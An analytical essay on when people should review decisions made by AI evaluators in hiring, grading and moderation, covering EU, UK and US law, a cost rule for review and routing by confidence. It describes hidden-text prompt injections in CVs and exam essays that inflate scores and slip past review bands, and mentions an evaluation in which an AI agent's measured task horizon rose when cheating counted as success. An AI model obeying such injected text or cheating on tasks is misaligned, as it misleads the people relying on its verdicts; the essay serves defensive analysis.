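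**Planted test cases.** An operator can add submissions with known flaws to the queue and count how many the reviewer catches, as Wilson and colleagues did with their unqualified applicant. Reviewers then also see manipulation more often. If 1% of résumés contain hidden text, planting ten more in every 1,000 doubles the number a reviewer encounters. Because the operator knows the right answer, the reviewer can also get immediate feedback. *Human learning* argues that researchers have neglected this kind of feedback, and that giving people the correct answer after each case helps them learn which sources to trust. Whether this works as well in everyday reviewing as in a laboratory is an open question.

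Training may help a little too. In the University of Washington experiment, participants who took a test of unconscious racial associations before screening chose applicants who didn't fit common stereotypes about 13% more often, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

**Reviewers need enough time.** The Cigna figures show that a workload can make real review impossible, whatever the reviewer's intentions. Someone who has to clear 400 applications in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, even without breaks. An operator can time a few careful readers and set the quota from their pace. More time doesn't guarantee independence, though. Participants in the résumé experiment had about a minute for each qualified applicant, a limit chosen to match real screening, and still followed the AI. No group had a longer limit, so the study can't show how much extra time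 would have helped.

**Tracking how often reviewers overrule the AI.** A reviewer who never overrules anything may be signing without looking, or may be working with a very good evaluator. A higher rate isn't proof of care either. In this invented example, the AI gets 50 of 1,000 verdicts wrong:

| Reviewer | Verdicts overruled | Wrong verdicts corrected | Right verdicts spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
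| Signs everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Overrules at random | 50 | 2 or 3 | 47 or 48 |
| Reads carefully | 50 | 40 | 10 |

Managers can't tell the last two reviewers apart by their overrule rates, but they can with planted cases. The rate is more useful when tracked over time, because reviewers' habits change. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* mentions a 2018 study in which judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back to their old habits, so a single measurement soon after the launch would have been misleading. Managers should avoid turning the rate into a target. A reviewer who has to overrule 5% of verdicts can pick them at random, and one who has to stay within 1% of the algorithm, as at naviHealth, has little room to disagree with it.

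## When does the law require a human reviewer?

The patients' surviving claims against Cigna rely on specific promises and rules that a doctor would decide. Few AI evaluators are covered by similar promises or rules, so whether a person must review a case usually depends on general laws about automated decisions. These laws set very different conditions, as an example can show. An employer receives 1,000 applications, and an AI evaluator scores them. Software rejects the 900 with the lowest scores, and a recruiter reads only the other 100.

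### Decisions without a person in the EU and the UK

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has been the EU's main privacy law since May 2018. Its Article 22 (GDPR.eu, *Art. 22 GDPR Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*) covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects on a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must also let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

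Although the article describes a right, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) treats it as a prohibition in principle, as the law firm Bristows explains in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* An employer without a valid exception therefore breaks the law even if no applicant complains.

The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the SCHUFA ruling, makes it harder for an employer to avoid Article 22 by putting a person between the score and the rejection letter. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts, but the banks that receive its scores decide on the loans.

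The difficult question in the SCHUFA case was whether a credit score counts as a decision. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), nobody seriously disputed that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically or that refusing credit was a significant enough decision. The CJEU held on 7 December 2023 that a score counts as a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Banks refused a loan "in almost all cases" after a poor score, according to TLT's *Schufa case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22*, so SCHUFA was itself making automated decisions.

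The ruling sets no numerical threshold for "strongly." An employer who rejects 99 of every 100 low-scoring applicants presumably meets the test, but it's unclear whether one who rejects 70 does. The ruling could also apply to companies that sell screening software, if employers follow their scores as closely as the banks followed SCHUFA's.

The UK kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new rules, in force since February 2026, let organisations automate most significant decisions, although tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. The organisation must tell people about the decision, let them respond and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask. A British employer can therefore reject applicants automatically without relying on one of the old exceptions, as long as someone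 is available to answer applicants who object.

### Oversight of the system, and complaints about posts

The EU's AI Act imposes duties for high-risk systems, whether or not anyone objects to a decision. These include systems that filter job applications, evaluate candidates, decide admission to a school or university, or assess what students have learned. The EU has delayed the duties for these systems until December 2027.

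Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies that develop high-risk AI systems, such as those that grade essays or screen job applications, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Article 26 requires the employer or school using such a system to assign that oversight to suitable people. Neither article requires a person to read every essay or application. A school could probably comply by having a trained teacher monitor the AI grader and correct marks that look wrong, without anyone reading most of the essays.

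Content moderation isn't on the AI Act's high-risk list, but Article 20(6) of the Digital Services Act covers users' complaints about removed posts and suspended accounts. Platforms must decide these complaints under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff, not solely by automated means. The rule has applied to most platforms since February 2024, with an exemption for small companies. Platforms can still make the original decision automatically, so a user who doesn't complain may never get a human review.

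### California and Colorado

From 1 January 2027, businesses must follow new California privacy rules when they make significant decisions, for example about hiring, education or housing, without human involvement. They must tell people in advance and either let them opt out of the automated process or let them appeal to a person who can overturn the decision.

Zweifel-Keegan (2026) points out in *A view from DC* that these rules don't cover smaller companies. They apply only to a business that has annual revenue of roughly $28 million or more, handles the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earns more than half its revenue from selling or sharing personal data. In hiring and admissions, a covered business doesn't have to offer an opt-out or an appeal if it uses the system solely to assess a person's ability to perform and the system does so without unlawful discrimination.

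A second Californian law covers firing and discipline. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’*, employers may not rely solely on an automated system for these decisions. An employer who relies "primarily" on one must have a person corroborate the result, and may not use the result if that person can't corroborate it. The law doesn't define "primarily", so the courts will probably have to decide what it means.

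National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* notes that the version Newsom vetoed in 2025 would also have covered hiring and promotion. The law he signed protects people who already have a job, which leaves applicants with only the privacy rules.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies more widely than California's privacy rules, which depend on whether a person took part in the decision. Colorado's law can apply even if a person made the decision, as long as the AI's output was more than a trivial factor and affected the result. Someone can invoke it after an "adverse outcome", such as being refused a job, a university place, a loan or insurance. It applies to decisions from 1 January 2027 and replaces a 2024 AI law that never took effect.

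Someone who gets an adverse outcome in Colorado can ask for "meaningful human review and reconsideration", but only "to the extent commercially reasonable". They can also correct wrong facts, but not the score itself. For example, an applicant could point out that the software missed five years of experience, but couldn't demand a correction because a score of 40 out of 100 seemed too low. The law excludes content moderation and advertising. Schools covered by federal student records law can use their existing appeals procedures.

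Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with fines of up to $20,000 per violation, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026). Until 2030, if the attorney general thinks a violation can be fixed, the company generally gets 60 days to fix it before facing enforcement. The detailed rules are unfinished. State officials published an interim draft on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), Crenshaw asks on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for another twelve months to comply. Officials have offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", a promise that Crenshaw says wouldn't bind them.

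### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's software and was rejected each time. One rejection arrived at 1:30 on a weekend morning, which made him doubt that a person had read his application, according to Financial Express' *‘Job application rejected at 1:30 AM’*. He sued Workday in 2023, arguing that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability.

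In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let the case continue, partly on the theory that Workday might be acting as an "agent" of the employers. On 22 June 2026, she denied most of Workday's latest request to dismiss the claims. She let claims under California's employment discrimination law and the federal disability law proceed but dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds, according to Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026).

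Some of these applicants neither live in California nor applied for jobs there. California law may still apply, lawyers at Duane Morris explain in the firm's *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, because the plaintiffs allege that Workday designed and ran the tools from its California headquarters and that the scores and rejections originated there. The judge found this sufficient at an early stage of the case, but hasn't decided whether the tools discriminated.

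Workday denies the claims and says in ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* that its customers "maintain full control of their hiring process". The banks that used SCHUFA's scores also had formal control of their loans, but the CJEU looked at what they did with the scores. Lin hasn't made a comparable finding about employers. Even if Mobley wins, his case wouldn't by itself create a right to a human reviewer, because it concerns discrimination. An employer could discriminate with a person reading every application, or avoid discriminating with a fully automatic system.

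### What makes human involvement meaningful?

These laws would achieve little if a reviewer's signature were enough to satisfy them. They differ in what they require of the reviewer and in what the reviewer has to look at, and the second difference matters more for manipulation.

| Rule | The person must | The person must look at |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, as EU data protection authorities interpret it | Have the authority and competence to change the decision | All the relevant data |
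| UK rules | Be involved in a "meaningful" way, which the Act doesn't define | Nothing specified |
| AI Act | Have training and authority, understand the system's limits and be able to override it | Nothing specified for individual cases |
| Digital Services Act, complaints | Have appropriate qualifications | Nothing specified |
| California, privacy rules | Know how to interpret the output and have authority to change the decision | The output and any other relevant information |
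| California, firing and discipline | Corroborate the output | The data behind it, or other supporting information |
| Colorado | Have training and authority, and not "default to the system output" | Relevant, available primary evidence |

The UK Act gives one factor for judging whether human involvement is meaningful, which is how far the decision depended on profiling (automated analysis of a person's characteristics or behaviour). Ministers can define meaningful involvement more precisely in regulations. For now, the most useful guide is the ICO's view that a manager who glances at low-scoring candidates before rejecting them is rubber-stamping.

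The AI Act requires that the people overseeing a system can remain aware of automation bias. This is a modest requirement, given that participants in the University of Washington experiment followed biased recommendations even when they thought the recommendations were poor.

Colorado's definition comes closest to requiring someone to examine the submission. For a job application, the primary evidence is presumably the CV and the applicant's answers, so reading only the AI's summary wouldn't be enough. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, the August draft rules would also strengthen the reviewer's independence. Proving that a reviewer defaulted to the score will still be hard, since agreeing with it isn't proof.

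Under California's firing law, a reviewer can miss manipulation because the law lets them corroborate a result with the data that produced it. Suppose a delivery driver's rating drops sharply because a group posted false complaints, and the software recommends firing him. A reviewer who checks the complaints will find that they match the rating. The law also allows other evidence, such as personnel files and interviews with witnesses, but an employer can choose to check only the complaints because that is quicker.

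### The 900 rejected applicants

In the example, nobody reads the 900 applications. Assume that the employer is large enough for California's rules to apply and that the applicants live in the place in question.

| Law | What a rejected applicant can get |
|---|---|
| GDPR | Protection from automatic rejection unless an exception applies, and human intervention if the exception is a contract or consent |
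| UK rules | Human intervention on request |
| AI Act, from December 2027 | An explanation of the system's role, but no individual review |
| California, privacy rules | An opt-out or a human appeal, unless the hiring exception applies |
| California, firing and discipline | Nothing, because the law doesn't cover hiring |
| Colorado | Human review on request, if commercially reasonable |

The employer's best argument under the GDPR is that it can't hire anyone without an automatic first selection. EU data protection authorities accept in their guidelines that this may be true with tens of thousands of applications. The argument is much weaker with 1,000, which one person could read in about two working weeks at five minutes each. Relying on applicants' consent isn't a safe alternative, because people who need a job can't easily refuse.

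In Colorado, the time an employer spends on human review depends on how many applicants request it. If all 900 did, reading their applications would take 75 hours, and the employer would have saved almost no time by using the AI. If one in ten did, it would take seven and a half hours, which seems hard to call commercially unreasonable. The employer has 30 days to explain the decision and tell applicants about their right to a review, so it may have filled the job before they ask for one.

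If the recruiter only clicked "confirm" on each of the 900 rejections, the EU and UK rules would probably still treat them as solely automated, because the review would be nominal. The click wouldn't meet California's test for human involvement either, and in Colorado the right to a review doesn't depend on whether a person took part.

### Who can object to a false pass?

Suppose that ten of the 100 applicants who passed had hidden text in their CVs. None of these laws gives anyone a right to have those ten applications reviewed. The ten have no reason to ask for a review, and the other applicants don't know that they cheated. The recruiter will read their CVs only because the employer chose to organise hiring that way. If the software had offered jobs directly to the top ten applicants, no one would have had to read their CVs.

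The honest applicants they displaced are among the 900 and may be able to get a review. But the reviewer would look at the applicant's own CV and might agree that it is slightly weaker than the ones that passed. Even if the reviewer overturns the rejection, nothing in that CV would show that someone else's false score caused it.

Requiring more disclosure could also help manipulators slightly. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would require an employer to disclose an applicant's score if it was a main reason for the rejection. This would help honest applicants understand what went wrong, but it would also let someone who sends doctored CVs to many employers compare how different versions score. Waiting up to 30 days for each score would make that slow.

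The rules may protect people whom an employer wrongly accuses of manipulation. Suppose an applicant uses a CV template that contains hidden text without knowing it, and a detector rejects the CV. The rejection is an adverse decision, and in the UK the applicant can ask for a human review. The applicant may not have that right in Colorado, where the law excludes some technology for preventing fraud. It gives identity checks as an example, but it is unclear whether a filter for hidden text would also qualify.

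Article 15 of the AI Act is the main provision here that deals directly with manipulation. It requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their output, including, where appropriate, through measures against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". A hidden command in a CV seems to fit that description. An invented job fits less well, because a model that gives credit for experience listed in the CV hasn't malfunctioned.

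Article 15 makes the company that develops the system responsible for the system's technical defences. A company could meet this duty with better detectors and no human reviewers. The duty, like the other high-risk duties, doesn't apply until December 2027.

The Digital Services Act comes closer to giving people a right to challenge a false pass. Someone who reports a post as illegal can complain if the platform leaves it online, and the platform can't decide that complaint by automated means alone. A person who finds a threat against them can therefore get qualified staff involved even if the AI evaluator passed it. But this works only if someone reports the post, which a drug seller's customers won't do.

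## Which decisions should keep a human reviewer?

The law mostly offers human review to people who object to a decision, which seldom exposes an undeserved pass. Operators therefore have to decide where else a person should read the submission. The evaluator's error rate isn't enough to decide this. Two evaluators that each get 2% of verdicts wrong may need very different amounts of review, depending on who wants the errors, how much harm they do and whether anyone would notice them.

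### Who wants the error, and what they can change

*A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) mentions a machine-learning tool in Flint, Michigan, that was very good at finding defective water pipes. In 2018, under pressure from residents, the city gave up the tool and returned the choice to people, who found far fewer. Because a pipe can't change the evidence about itself, people had only the tool's ordinary errors to correct, and they were worse at the task than the tool was.

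Manipulation requires a motive and some control over the evidence. A loan applicant has the motive, but can do little to fool a model that uses only the bank's own records of past repayments, so a human reviewer would mainly be there to catch ordinary errors. If the bank also asks applicants to explain their finances in a letter, the model's input includes text the applicant controls, which gives the bank a new reason to have a person read the letter too.

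Sometimes someone other than the submitter has a motive to manipulate the result, as when a person files false reports against a rival's account. Operators therefore need to ask separately who would want a false pass and who would want a false fail, and what each of those people can change.

A submitter may be an AI agent. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, estimated the longest software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled human. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considers neither figure robust.

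### How much harm it does, and whether anyone finds out

Reversing a verdict doesn't always undo the harm. Meta restored the No Kings account after about 90 minutes, but it was offline during a national day of protest. The same delay would hardly matter for an account that posts holiday photos, so an automatic suspension with a quick appeal would be enough. A university that wrongly rejects an applicant in March can still offer a place if it corrects the mistake soon, but by October the course has already started.

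One kind of error is often worse than the other. Viewers may lose their savings if a platform wrongly approves a scam advert, whereas an advertiser loses a few days of sales if the platform wrongly refuses an honest one. The platform might reasonably have people check risky approvals and leave refusals to the machine.

But Huq points out that if people review only one kind of verdict, their own mistakes will also be unevenly distributed. A reviewer who sees only refusals can change them only into approvals, so every wrong change is an undeserved approval. That may take welfare money from someone who needs it more, or release someone on bail who goes on to commit a violent crime.

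Operators also need to know whether they would discover an error without a reviewer. In Flint, a crew that dug up a sound pipe knew immediately that the choice was wrong, but a defective pipe that nobody had picked stayed in the ground undetected. In hiring, interviews expose many of the unsuitable applicants who pass the screening, so a reviewer is more useful for checking rejected applications. If the employer hires straight from the ranking without interviews, the applications that passed need a reviewer as well.

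When errors stay hidden, a lack of complaints is weak evidence that decisions are correct. The operator can't know the error rate unless someone checks the decisions.

### Whether a trick spreads, and whether a reader could spot it

Repeating a trick increases the damage it can do, but also makes finding one instance more useful. Suppose a platform wrongly approves 100 adverts out of 10,000. If they come from 100 unrelated advertisers, a reviewer who finds one has caught 1% of the errors. If they all come from one seller who reused a template, the reviewer can have the other 99 removed the same afternoon.

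Whether a decision needs human review can therefore depend on how many people face the same evaluator. A village scholarship with 20 applicants may need no special review if each award is small. A model that grades an entire country's essays does need it, even if one inflated mark does little harm, because thousands of students could learn the same trick. People don't need to read every essay forever, though, because software can often search for a trick once a person has found it.

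A human reviewer also has to be able to detect the manipulation. Comparing the displayed page with the extracted text will reveal a hidden command but not an invented job. In the experiment with fake hotel reviews, people could tell whether a review was fake only 55% of the time, so paying someone to read the reviews would add little. A travel site would do better to check whether the person who posted the review had ever booked the room.

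Sometimes a reviewer has no sound standard to check a score against. Huq argues that if nothing measurable tracks job performance well, employers should stop using machines to evaluate employees, and he mentions the same objection to software that rates teachers. A reviewer who checks a teacher's score against the data behind it can confirm that the score was calculated correctly, but not whether the teacher is good.

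### When is a review worth its cost?

These considerations fit into a simple rule. An operator should have a person review a case when

$$q \times r \times H > c$$

where $q$ is the chance that the verdict is wrong, $r$ is the chance that the reviewer corrects a wrong verdict, $H$ is the harm a wrong verdict does and $c$ is the cost of the review. A submitter with a strong motive and control over the evidence raises $q$. Severe harm that nobody can undo raises $H$. A manipulation that people can't see lowers $r$.

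If $q$ is 1%, $r$ is 50% and $H$ is 1,000, a review prevents an average harm of 5. With a cost of 4, it is worth doing. If the reviewer catches only 30% of wrong verdicts, the benefit drops to 3 and the review costs more than it saves. (The units could be pounds or hours, as long as $H$ and $c$ use the same one.)

The operator can get $q$ badly wrong by measuring it on honest submissions. Suppose the evaluator misjudges 0.5% of cases through ordinary error and another 0.5% because of manipulation. Such a test would put the benefit of review at about 2.5 instead of the real 5, and the operator would drop the reviewer.

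Besides costing money, human review causes delay, and some of the work is unpleasant or worse. RTÉ's *Meta says AI rollout will reduce reliance on external vendors* quotes Meta as saying that repetitive reviews of graphic content are better suited to technology. Sparing people that work is a benefit, even if it also saves Meta money.

The idea behind the rule is old in American law. Huq cites Judge Henry Friendly, who observed in 1975 that every procedural safeguard uses limited resources, and that at some point the protection it adds isn't worth the resources it uses.

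The rule also leaves out correct verdicts that a reviewer wrongly overturns. If the reviewer in the example does this to one correct verdict in 500, and each such mistake is as harmful as one of the AI's, the benefit falls from 5 to about 3, which is below the cost of 4.

### What the cost rule leaves out

Two people applying the rule to the same case can disagree because they count different harms. In the earlier example of 1,000 applicants, the evaluator wrongly rejected 15 of the 950 people it turned away, or about 1.6%. Assume that a reviewer would correct half of those errors at a cost of 4 per application. If we value an applicant's loss of a fair chance at the job at 1,000, the average benefit of reviewing a rejection is 7.9, which exceeds the cost, so someone should read the rejections. The employer loses much less, because it interviews a slightly worse candidate instead. If we value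 that loss at 200, the average benefit is only 1.6, and an employer who considers only its own interests won't pay for the review.

Deterrence can make human review worth its cost. Suppose 10 of 1,000 submissions are successful manipulations and the evaluator makes no other mistakes. The reviewer is again the one who catches only 30% of wrong verdicts. Reviewing all 1,000 submissions costs 4,000 and corrects three verdicts, which saves 3,000. But if half of the manipulators don't try because they know a person will read their work, the review prevents five wrong verdicts and corrects 1.5 of the other five, which saves 6,500. An operator who counts only corrected errors would cancel this review even though it saves more than it costs.

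Penalties deter cheating only if being caught depends on having cheated. Huq discusses this, drawing on philosophers who distinguish evidence about what a person did from statistics about people like them. A penalty based only on such statistics doesn't deter, since it falls on people whatever they do. A school that marks students down because their style resembles that of known cheats gives them no reason to be honest. But a reviewer who finds an injected instruction in the file has evidence that wouldn't exist if the student had written an honest essay (or used a clean template).

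The rule also treats each case separately, so it misses the benefit that reviewing one case can have for others. A case with a harm of 100 gives an average benefit of 0.5 at the original rates, far below the cost of 4. If finding the trick would let the operator correct 20 other verdicts, the benefit rises to 10.5. This extra benefit exists only while the trick is unknown, so it supports reviewing some low-harm cases but gives little reason to review all of them.

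Finally, *Humans in the Loop* (2023) treats correcting errors as only one of the roles people can have in automated decisions. Some philosophers and lawyers think the most important role has nothing to do with accuracy.

### Do institutions owe people a human decision?

Under the cost rule, an operator may drop the human reviewer once the evaluator is good enough. The opposing view is that institutions owe people a human decision on some matters, even if a machine would decide just as well.

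Many governments have endorsed a right to a human decision. *The right to human decision*, a paper on its law and ethics, lists the African Union, Canada, China, the EU and the United States among them. Some proposals let people contest an AI decision before a human reviewer, some let them opt out of AI beforehand, and some exclude machines from certain decisions. *From digital rights to international human rights*, from the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI, describes growing acceptance of the right across regions, but notes that laws still differ on which decisions they cover and how much human involvement they require.

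Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, thinks the right is a mistake. He writes about state decisions, such as those about bail and welfare, and about tools that make predictions from past data. His argument therefore applies only indirectly to a private employer or to a language model that reads essays.

He starts with accuracy, arguing that American law entitles people to a process that keeps errors to an acceptable level, not to the right result in every case. If human reviewers raise the overall number of errors, a right to review makes the process worse. He cites studies in which probation officers overrode a risk assessment tool and made its predictions less accurate. He also treats the federal sentencing guidelines as a very simple algorithm. After the Supreme Court gave judges more freedom to depart from them in 2005, the differences between judges' sentences grew sharply,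 and in some places almost doubled.

Huq also considers a case that seems to favour human review. Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, couldn't get federal housing assistance after failing an automated background check. One conscientious person eventually checked the result and found it was wrong. It seems obvious that everyone in her position should have their result checked this way.

But a right to review would also attract people whom the machine had correctly refused. Huq expects wealth and education to be better predictors of who appeals than the merits of the case, and he doubts that a reviewer can easily tell true stories from false ones. This is a serious problem where people manipulate evaluations, because an appeal is another evaluation, and someone who invented a job to impress the AI can also describe it to a human reviewer.

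Huq is just as sceptical that human review protects dignity. In an overloaded welfare office or court, an official with power over you may rank you in minutes, discuss your faults in public and perhaps take a dislike to you. Some people would rather deal with a machine. Instead of a right to a human decision, Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", one that is accurate and respects fairness and privacy. He argues that reviewers who correct individual cases can keep a bad system going, while testing and improving the system helps everyone.

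Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, defends this position in *A Right to a Better Decision*, published in The Regulatory Review. He thinks people should ask for better decisions, whether from humans or machines, and that they may one day demand a right to have a machine decide. His examples include eBay's automated tool for resolving disputes between buyers and sellers. Customers who use it are apparently more likely to return to the site than those who never had a dispute.

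Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, accepts for the sake of argument that the AI is accurate and unbiased, and still thinks something is missing. When a court sentences someone to life in prison, or an insurer refuses to pay for life-saving treatment, that person deserves a decision from someone who understands what it means for their life. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight. It requires a person to take on the decision and communicate it, which is more than being available to blame if it turns out to be wrong. People who hand such decisions to machines also lose something, because they stop exercising their own judgement and responsibility. (Susienka lists Huq among the advocates of a right to a human decision, though he argues against it.)

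Others reach a similar conclusion for different reasons. *Strange Loops* (2019) summarises an argument by Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson that equality requires the person who judges and the person judged to be able to change places, which is impossible when a model is the judge. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) dispute the premise that human judgement is so flawed that machines must be an improvement. They argue that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that this comparison neglects.

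The best reply to Susienka is that a right to a human decision doesn't ensure that a person bears the moral weight of it. According to ProPublica, Cigna's doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each denial, which is too little time to take moral responsibility for it. And if human reviewers do make more mistakes, the right also harms some people. A prisoner who would have gone free under the more accurate system may find little comfort in having been sentenced by a human.

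The best reply to Huq is that his evidence on accuracy comes from predictions about crime, where statistical tools do well and the people they judge can't write a command into the file. People are much better than an unprotected AI grader at rejecting an essay that contains an instruction to award full marks. Under Huq's basic test, a tool is well calibrated if it doesn't rely on flawed training data and meets common industry standards. An AI evaluator could pass that test and still follow a hidden instruction. Huq could add resistance to manipulation to his definition without giving up his theory, but someone would then have to look at real submissions to check whether the system met the new requirement.

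The two sides disagree less than they first seem to. Huq doesn't want machines to make decisions that involve ethical judgement, which rules out automating many of the cases that trouble Susienka. Susienka limits her claim to fundamental interests, especially life and liberty, and wants public debate to settle which decisions qualify. They disagree most clearly about cases such as bail. Huq sees bail as a prediction about what someone will do, so a judge has little to add if the tool predicts better. Susienka sees it as the state deciding whether to lock a person up, and thinks someone still needs to make that decision even when predictions improve.

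In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) also concludes that the right has failed both to ensure accuracy and to protect dignity. But the lesson he draws differs from Huq's. He wants human involvement "before, after, and above the loop", with legal ways for people to shape and contest automated decisions.

For most AI evaluation, the cost rule seems the better guide. Nobody's dignity depends on who marks a spelling quiz, and Susienka doesn't claim that it does. It is harder to say which rule should apply to expulsion from a university or a ban that ends someone's business. Neither threatens life or liberty, but both can change the course of a life. It seems reasonable to require a human decision in these cases even if review narrowly fails the cost rule, provided that the reviewer has time to consider the case. Without that time, the institution pays for a review that doesn't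 give the person affected the respect that justified it.

### Applying the criteria to five decisions

The table assumes an ordinary version of each decision: the quiz counts for little, the final exam takes place in a supervised hall and determines whether a student graduates, and the account has existed for years.

| Decision | Who wants an error, and what they control | Harm of a wrong verdict | Would it come to light? | Could one trick spread? | Could a reader spot it? | Human review |
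|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly quiz | The student, who writes the answers | Small, and later marks can make up for it | Often, if the teacher knows the class | Yes, week after week | Usually | Not routinely |
| Final exam | The student, who writes the answers | Large, and hard to undo after graduation | Low marks on appeal, high marks rarely | Yes, across the whole year group | Usually | Every paper |
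| First résumé sort | The applicant, who writes nearly everything | Moderate, but permanent once the job is filled | False passes at interview, false fails almost never | Yes, across many employers | Hidden text yes, invented jobs no | Some of the rejections |
| Ad approval | The advertiser, who controls the advert and the linked page | Small for most products, large for scams | Through complaints, after people have lost money | Yes, through copied templates | Often, if the reader opens the page | New advertisers in risky categories |
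| Account ban | A rival, who controls the reports but not the posts | Large if the owner's income depends on it | Yes, but the owner has to get someone's attention | Yes, against other accounts | Usually, by reading the posts | Before any permanent ban |

A quiz that doesn't need human review on its own may need it as part of a series. If each of 20 quizzes is worth 1% of the course mark, no single one justifies a review, but a student who uses the same trick on all of them has manipulated a fifth of the mark. The teacher could notice this without rereading all 20 quizzes by comparing the student's quiz average with something the student wrote in class.

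On the final exam, a person can read every paper even if an AI evaluator also grades them. A school system that already has two people grade each essay, as Estonia's does, could replace one of them with the AI and have the other grade without seeing the AI's score. This would save about half of the human reading and could still expose an injected command.

The first résumé sort is the least comfortable case, because the employer gains too little from correcting false rejections to read every application. It makes sense to read some of the rejected ones, since otherwise the employer has no idea how many good applicants it turns away. (In some places, the law requires more if an applicant asks.)

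Whether an advert or account needs a human reviewer depends on who is behind it. A person should approve adverts from a week-old company that promises high investment returns, but needn't approve the next advert from a bakery that has advertised bread for five years without a complaint. If the review takes a day, an honest new company loses very little. Nobody needs to read the posts before a platform deletes thousands of accounts that a spammer created this morning. Meta says it will keep people for the final rulings on appeals, but the table puts the reviewer earlier, before a permanent ban, because an artist or a shop can lose months of income while waiting for an appeal.

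### Alternatives to adding a reviewer

An operator who can't afford enough reviewers can instead reduce the harm a wrong verdict does. In the cost example, review is worth 5 when that harm is 1,000. Halving the harm lowers the benefit of review to 2.5, which is less than its cost of 4, so the case no longer needs a reviewer.

Organisations can make automated verdicts easier to reverse. A platform can hide an account for a day before closing it, keep the owner's posts and followers, and restore everything if the ban was wrong. It can show a new advert to a few hundred people and wait for complaints before showing it to a million. A college can make an offer conditional on a test in the first week. These measures help only if someone discovers the error in time, so they suit account bans much better than silent rejections.

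Another way is to make less depend on the verdict. An essay grader can comment on students' drafts without affecting their marks, so an inflated score gains them nothing. An employer can use the ranking to decide which applications to read first, and still read the others before filling the job. Reading every application gives up much of the time saved, though, and a recruiter who finds enough good candidates near the top may never read the rest.

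The operator can also rely on evidence that the submitter doesn't control. Baxi and colleagues recommend that screening systems depend less on free-form text in which applicants promote themselves. An employer can confirm a nursing licence in the official register, ask a former manager about a job, or give applicants a short task on its own premises. A school can have students write the final essay in a supervised room. An ad platform can require proof of who is paying. Each check has drawbacks, but a hidden sentence in a PDF can't alter the official register or an essay written under supervision. These checks also work against invented experience.

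Outside evidence can be wrong too, and the person it describes may not know that it exists. Catherine Taylor lost the housing assistance because of records she hadn't written and therefore couldn't correct. An employer or agency that relies on such records should show them to the person before it decides, and have someone available to check any disputed entry against its source.

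## How many cases should people check, and which ones?

Few operators can afford to have a person read every submission, so they need a rule for choosing. The usual routing rule sends people the cases in which the AI evaluator is least sure of its verdict. The engineer C. K. Chow worked out the mathematics of this "reject option" in 1970. Suppose the evaluator's preferred verdict has a probability $m$ of being right, a wrong verdict does harm $H$, and a review costs $c$. Accepting the verdict risks an average harm of $(1-m)H$, so a person should take over when

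$$(1-m)\,H > c$$

If a wrong verdict does 20 times as much harm as a review costs, people should read every case in which the evaluator's confidence is below 95%. This threshold follows from the cost rule if the reviewer never errs and the evaluator's confidence equals its chance of being right.

### Why manipulated cases escape review

When the work is honest, sending low-confidence scores to people catches many of the cases that need review. Texas does this for its school tests, the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR), where a scoring program has graded most written answers since December 2023. The program's score matched the human score on 72.5% of low-confidence short answers, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*. That is about 15 percentage points lower than in a random sample. Two human graders also agreed less often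 on these answers, so some of them were hard to grade.

The program's confidence is a prediction based on how well its scores matched human scores on earlier answers. If a new trick doesn't appear in those answers, the program has had no examples from which to learn to report low confidence in the resulting score. Confidence also depends on the submission, so a submitter who can raise the score may raise the confidence too.

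An operator can instead have people read any work that scores close to the pass mark. On the Estonian 27-point scale, with an invented pass mark of 14, people might review every score from 12 to 16. In the exam study by Karjus and colleagues, one injected sentence raised scores by 6.43 points on average.

| Honest score | Without the injection | With the injection |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Fails automatically | 11.43, fails automatically |
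| 7 | Fails automatically | 13.43, a person reads it |
| 10 | Fails automatically | 16.43, passes automatically |
| 13 | A person reads it | 19.43, passes automatically |

The essay that scored 10 before the trick should fail, but the trick raises its score above the review band, so it passes unread. The essay that scored 13 would have gone to a human reader, but it now skips review too. Review catches the essay that scored 7 only because the trick didn't raise its score above the band. A wider band wouldn't help much, because the largest gain in the study was 16 points, which would take an essay from 11 to full marks. To catch gains of that size, people would have to read every essay that passes.

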